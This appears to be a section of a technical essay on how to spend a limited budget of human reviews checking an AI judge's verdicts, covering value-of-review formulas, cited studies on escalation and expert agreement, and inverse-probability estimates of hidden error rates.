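Reversing a verdict without review makes sense in a two-way choice. If a verdict has only a 20% chance of being right, the opposite verdict has an 80% chance and costs nothing. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time therefore adds 10 points, not 70. For two-way choices, the value of a review is

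$$V = s\,\big(h - \max(a,\,1-a)\big)$$

so the very worst verdicts can be a poor use of people, provided that the operator can identify them reliably.

With human labels on 6% of the pairs, accuracy on HH-RLHF, a set of preferences between assistants' answers, rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with labels on 7% of the pairs. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as large on TL;DR. But Xu and colleagues took both the human labels and the correct answers from the same datasets, so the human labels always counted as correct. The experiment shows that the method finds GPT-4o's errors, but not how much accuracy would improve with reviewers who make mistakes.

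A human review may also improve more than one verdict, because the reward model generalizes the correction to similar pairs. In one test on HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds when each human label got four times the normal weight and doubtful machine labels were left out of training. Without those two steps, it reached only 75.8%.

*CropReward* (2026) has five models compare two crops of the same photograph and uses their disagreement to decide how many people judge the pair. Two people judge it if the models are unanimous, four if one model dissents, and six if the models split three to two. Models can also vote for a tie, and similar rules apply. People supply every final label, so they review even the pairs that all five models get wrong. This is practical for a dataset of 106,995 pairs with 20 trained annotators, but not for a team that can do only 500 reviews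 for 10,000 answers.

Reviewing disagreements may also change very little if the main judge is the stronger one. For *Whose Safety?* (2026), a person checked 34 cases where two models disagreed about whether to include a research paper in a survey, and sided with the main model in 29.

### When does a review pay for itself?

Content moderation companies can put a price on both reviews and errors. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (AAMAS 2026), Bachar, Levi and colleagues studied when a moderation model should escalate a case to a human reviewer. They estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of an error from the customers a company would lose. By their estimates, a review cost about 64% as much as an error.

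Their router is a simple regression that predicts whether the model's verdict is right. It uses the probabilities of the possible answers, the model's stated confidence and two answers the model can give instead of yes or no. One means that the evidence is inconclusive and the other that the policy doesn't cover the case. With GPT-4o mini on text, the router's AUROC was 0.93, against 0.84 for the best single confidence measure. On short videos, the router ranked errors better for some models and worse for others. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.68.

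Bachar and colleagues report that with GPT-4o mini on text, the router cut total cost from \$127 with no review to \$38. Their formula overstates the saving. It adds the cost of errors the router misses and also subtracts the cost of errors reviewers catch, so it counts each catch twice. The test set had 135 errors, so each error cost about \$0.94. Each review cost about \$0.60. The router's 148 reviews would therefore cost about \$89, and the errors it missed bring the total to roughly \$125.

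The router was still far better than a threshold on confidence, which would have required 331 reviews costing about \$199. But at these prices, escalation barely paid for itself. Assuming the reviewer catches every error ($h = 1$), a review is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 0.64. About two-thirds of the escalated verdicts were wrong, close to the break-even point. An operator whose errors cost a hundred times as much as a review should escalate far more.

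Bachar and colleagues also propose using the two special answers to decide how to handle a case. Cases with inconclusive evidence would go to senior reviewers, and cases that the policy doesn't cover would be used to update the guidelines. The model gave these answers on fewer than 5% of items, so they can't replace a general warning score.

### Who is able to review?

On specialist work, an ordinary reviewer may be no better than the judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to assess 135 research proposals written by a model. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The resulting benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferred choice 60% of the time, compared with an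 estimated 77% for human experts. Almost all the other models were close to chance.

That suggests sending such a pair to an expert would gain 17 points, but only on pairs like those in the benchmark. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs. Discussion alone didn't help, as agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement rose to 68% among judgments made with strong confidence after discussion, and requiring the wider score gap raised it further. On an ordinary pair, one expert's opinion therefore barely predicts another's, and an operator has little reason to think that a single expert would improve on the judge.

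The estimates are also uncertain. The 77% comes from combining scores that different researchers gave to the two proposals. Using only pairs in which another researcher scored both proposals gives 83%, but covers just 50 of the 92 pairs. The estimates might also change if the researchers had more time. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

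Better instructions may close part of the gap without experts. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same prompt. On those 18, models often preferred the proposal that answered the prompt more closely, despite an instruction in the rubric not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, the models' accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

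### Dividing 500 reviews

A team can set its review budget from the judge's error rate. *ACT as Human* (2025) recommends collecting enough human labels to cover the expected number of errors, plus a buffer because the model that looks for errors misses some. In its tests, a 10% buffer nearly eliminated the remaining loss in accuracy on four of six datasets. By this rule, the judge in the 10,000-answer example would need more than 2,000 reviews. A team that can review only 500 answers will leave most of the errors uncorrected, and it needs to know how many remain.

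A reasonable division would be:

| Purpose | Reviews | Which items |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting likely errors | 240 | The items with the highest expected value of review |
| Measuring hidden errors | 200 | A random sample of the other 9,760, including unanimous ones |
| Second and third opinions | 60 | Up to 30 items that a first reviewer found ambiguous, or on which the reviewer overturned a unanimous verdict |

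The operator should choose cases for the first group by $V$ if estimates of reviewers' accuracy exist, and otherwise by the best available warning score. Before choosing, the operator can exclude near-ties where a tie is an acceptable verdict. The rewriting test described earlier separates underspecified items from ambiguous ones. Once a reviewer has passed an underspecified item to whoever writes the instructions, it needs no more review.

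If 40% of the verdicts in the first group are wrong, as with the earlier flag, reviewers who are right 90% of the time would gain a net 72 correct verdicts there and about 19 in the random sample. Spending all 500 reviews on flagged items would gain 150, if the flag stayed equally accurate further down the list. Splitting the reviews therefore gives up about 59 correct verdicts in order to measure the errors that no flag finds.

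### Estimating the total number of errors

The operator can't estimate the judge's error rate by pooling all the reviews, because they contain too many suspect items. In this example, reviewers would find about 96 errors in the first group and 39 in the random sample. That is 135 errors in 440 items, or 31%, although the judge's true error rate is 20%.

The correction is to weight each reviewed item by the inverse of its chance of selection. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the judge was wrong on item $i$ and 0 if it was right, and let $\pi_i$ be the chance that the item had of being reviewed. The estimated error rate over all $N$ items is

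$$\hat e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{reviewed}} \frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

Reviewers see every item in the first group, so each has a weight of 1. In the random sample, $\pi_i$ is 200/9,760, so each item stands for 48.8 items:

$$\frac{96 + 39 \times 48.8}{10{,}000} = 20.0\%$$

The estimate is unbiased if the reviewers are right and the operator fixed the selection rule in advance. It isn't very precise. With 200 random reviews, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

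The two groups don't need a sharp boundary. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) gives each comparison its own probability of human review, lower for more expensive comparisons, and then selects comparisons at random using those probabilities. An operator could review 30% of suspect items and 2% of the rest, and the same formula would apply. Every item needs some chance of review. If a team reviews only disagreements, errors in unanimous items can never enter the estimate.

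### How many unanimous items to check

If 5% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains at least one error is

$$1 - 0.95^{\,n}$$

If 5% of an AI judge's verdicts are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 90 has a 99% chance. So if human reviewers check 59 randomly chosen verdicts and find no errors, the operator can rule out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. If they do find an error, the operator needs a larger sample to support the same conclusion.

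| Errors found | Reviews needed to rule out a 5% error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |

A team that wants room for error needs more than 59 reviews. Even if only 2% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, a sample of 59 would be free of errors just 30% of the time. Measuring a 5% error rate to within 2 points would take about 456 reviews, nearly the whole budget. In the division above, if 7,000 of the 9,760 items were unanimous, the random sample would include about 143 of them. If 5% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, those 143 would almost certainly include at least one error, but they would only allow the team to estimate the rate to within about 3.6 points.

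Reviewers' own mistakes matter more in this audit than anywhere else, because true errors are so rare. Suppose 5% of unanimous verdicts are wrong and reviewers are right 90% of the time on a two-way choice. They would disagree with the judge on

$$0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 14\%$$

of the items, and about two-thirds of those disagreements would be the reviewer's mistake. An operator who took them at face value would nearly triple the judge's apparent error rate. Among 143 unanimous items, there would be about 20 disagreements. Giving each one to two more people uses 40 of the 60 reserved opinions. If the readers' mistakes are independent and the majority of the three decides, the apparent error rate falls to about 6%.
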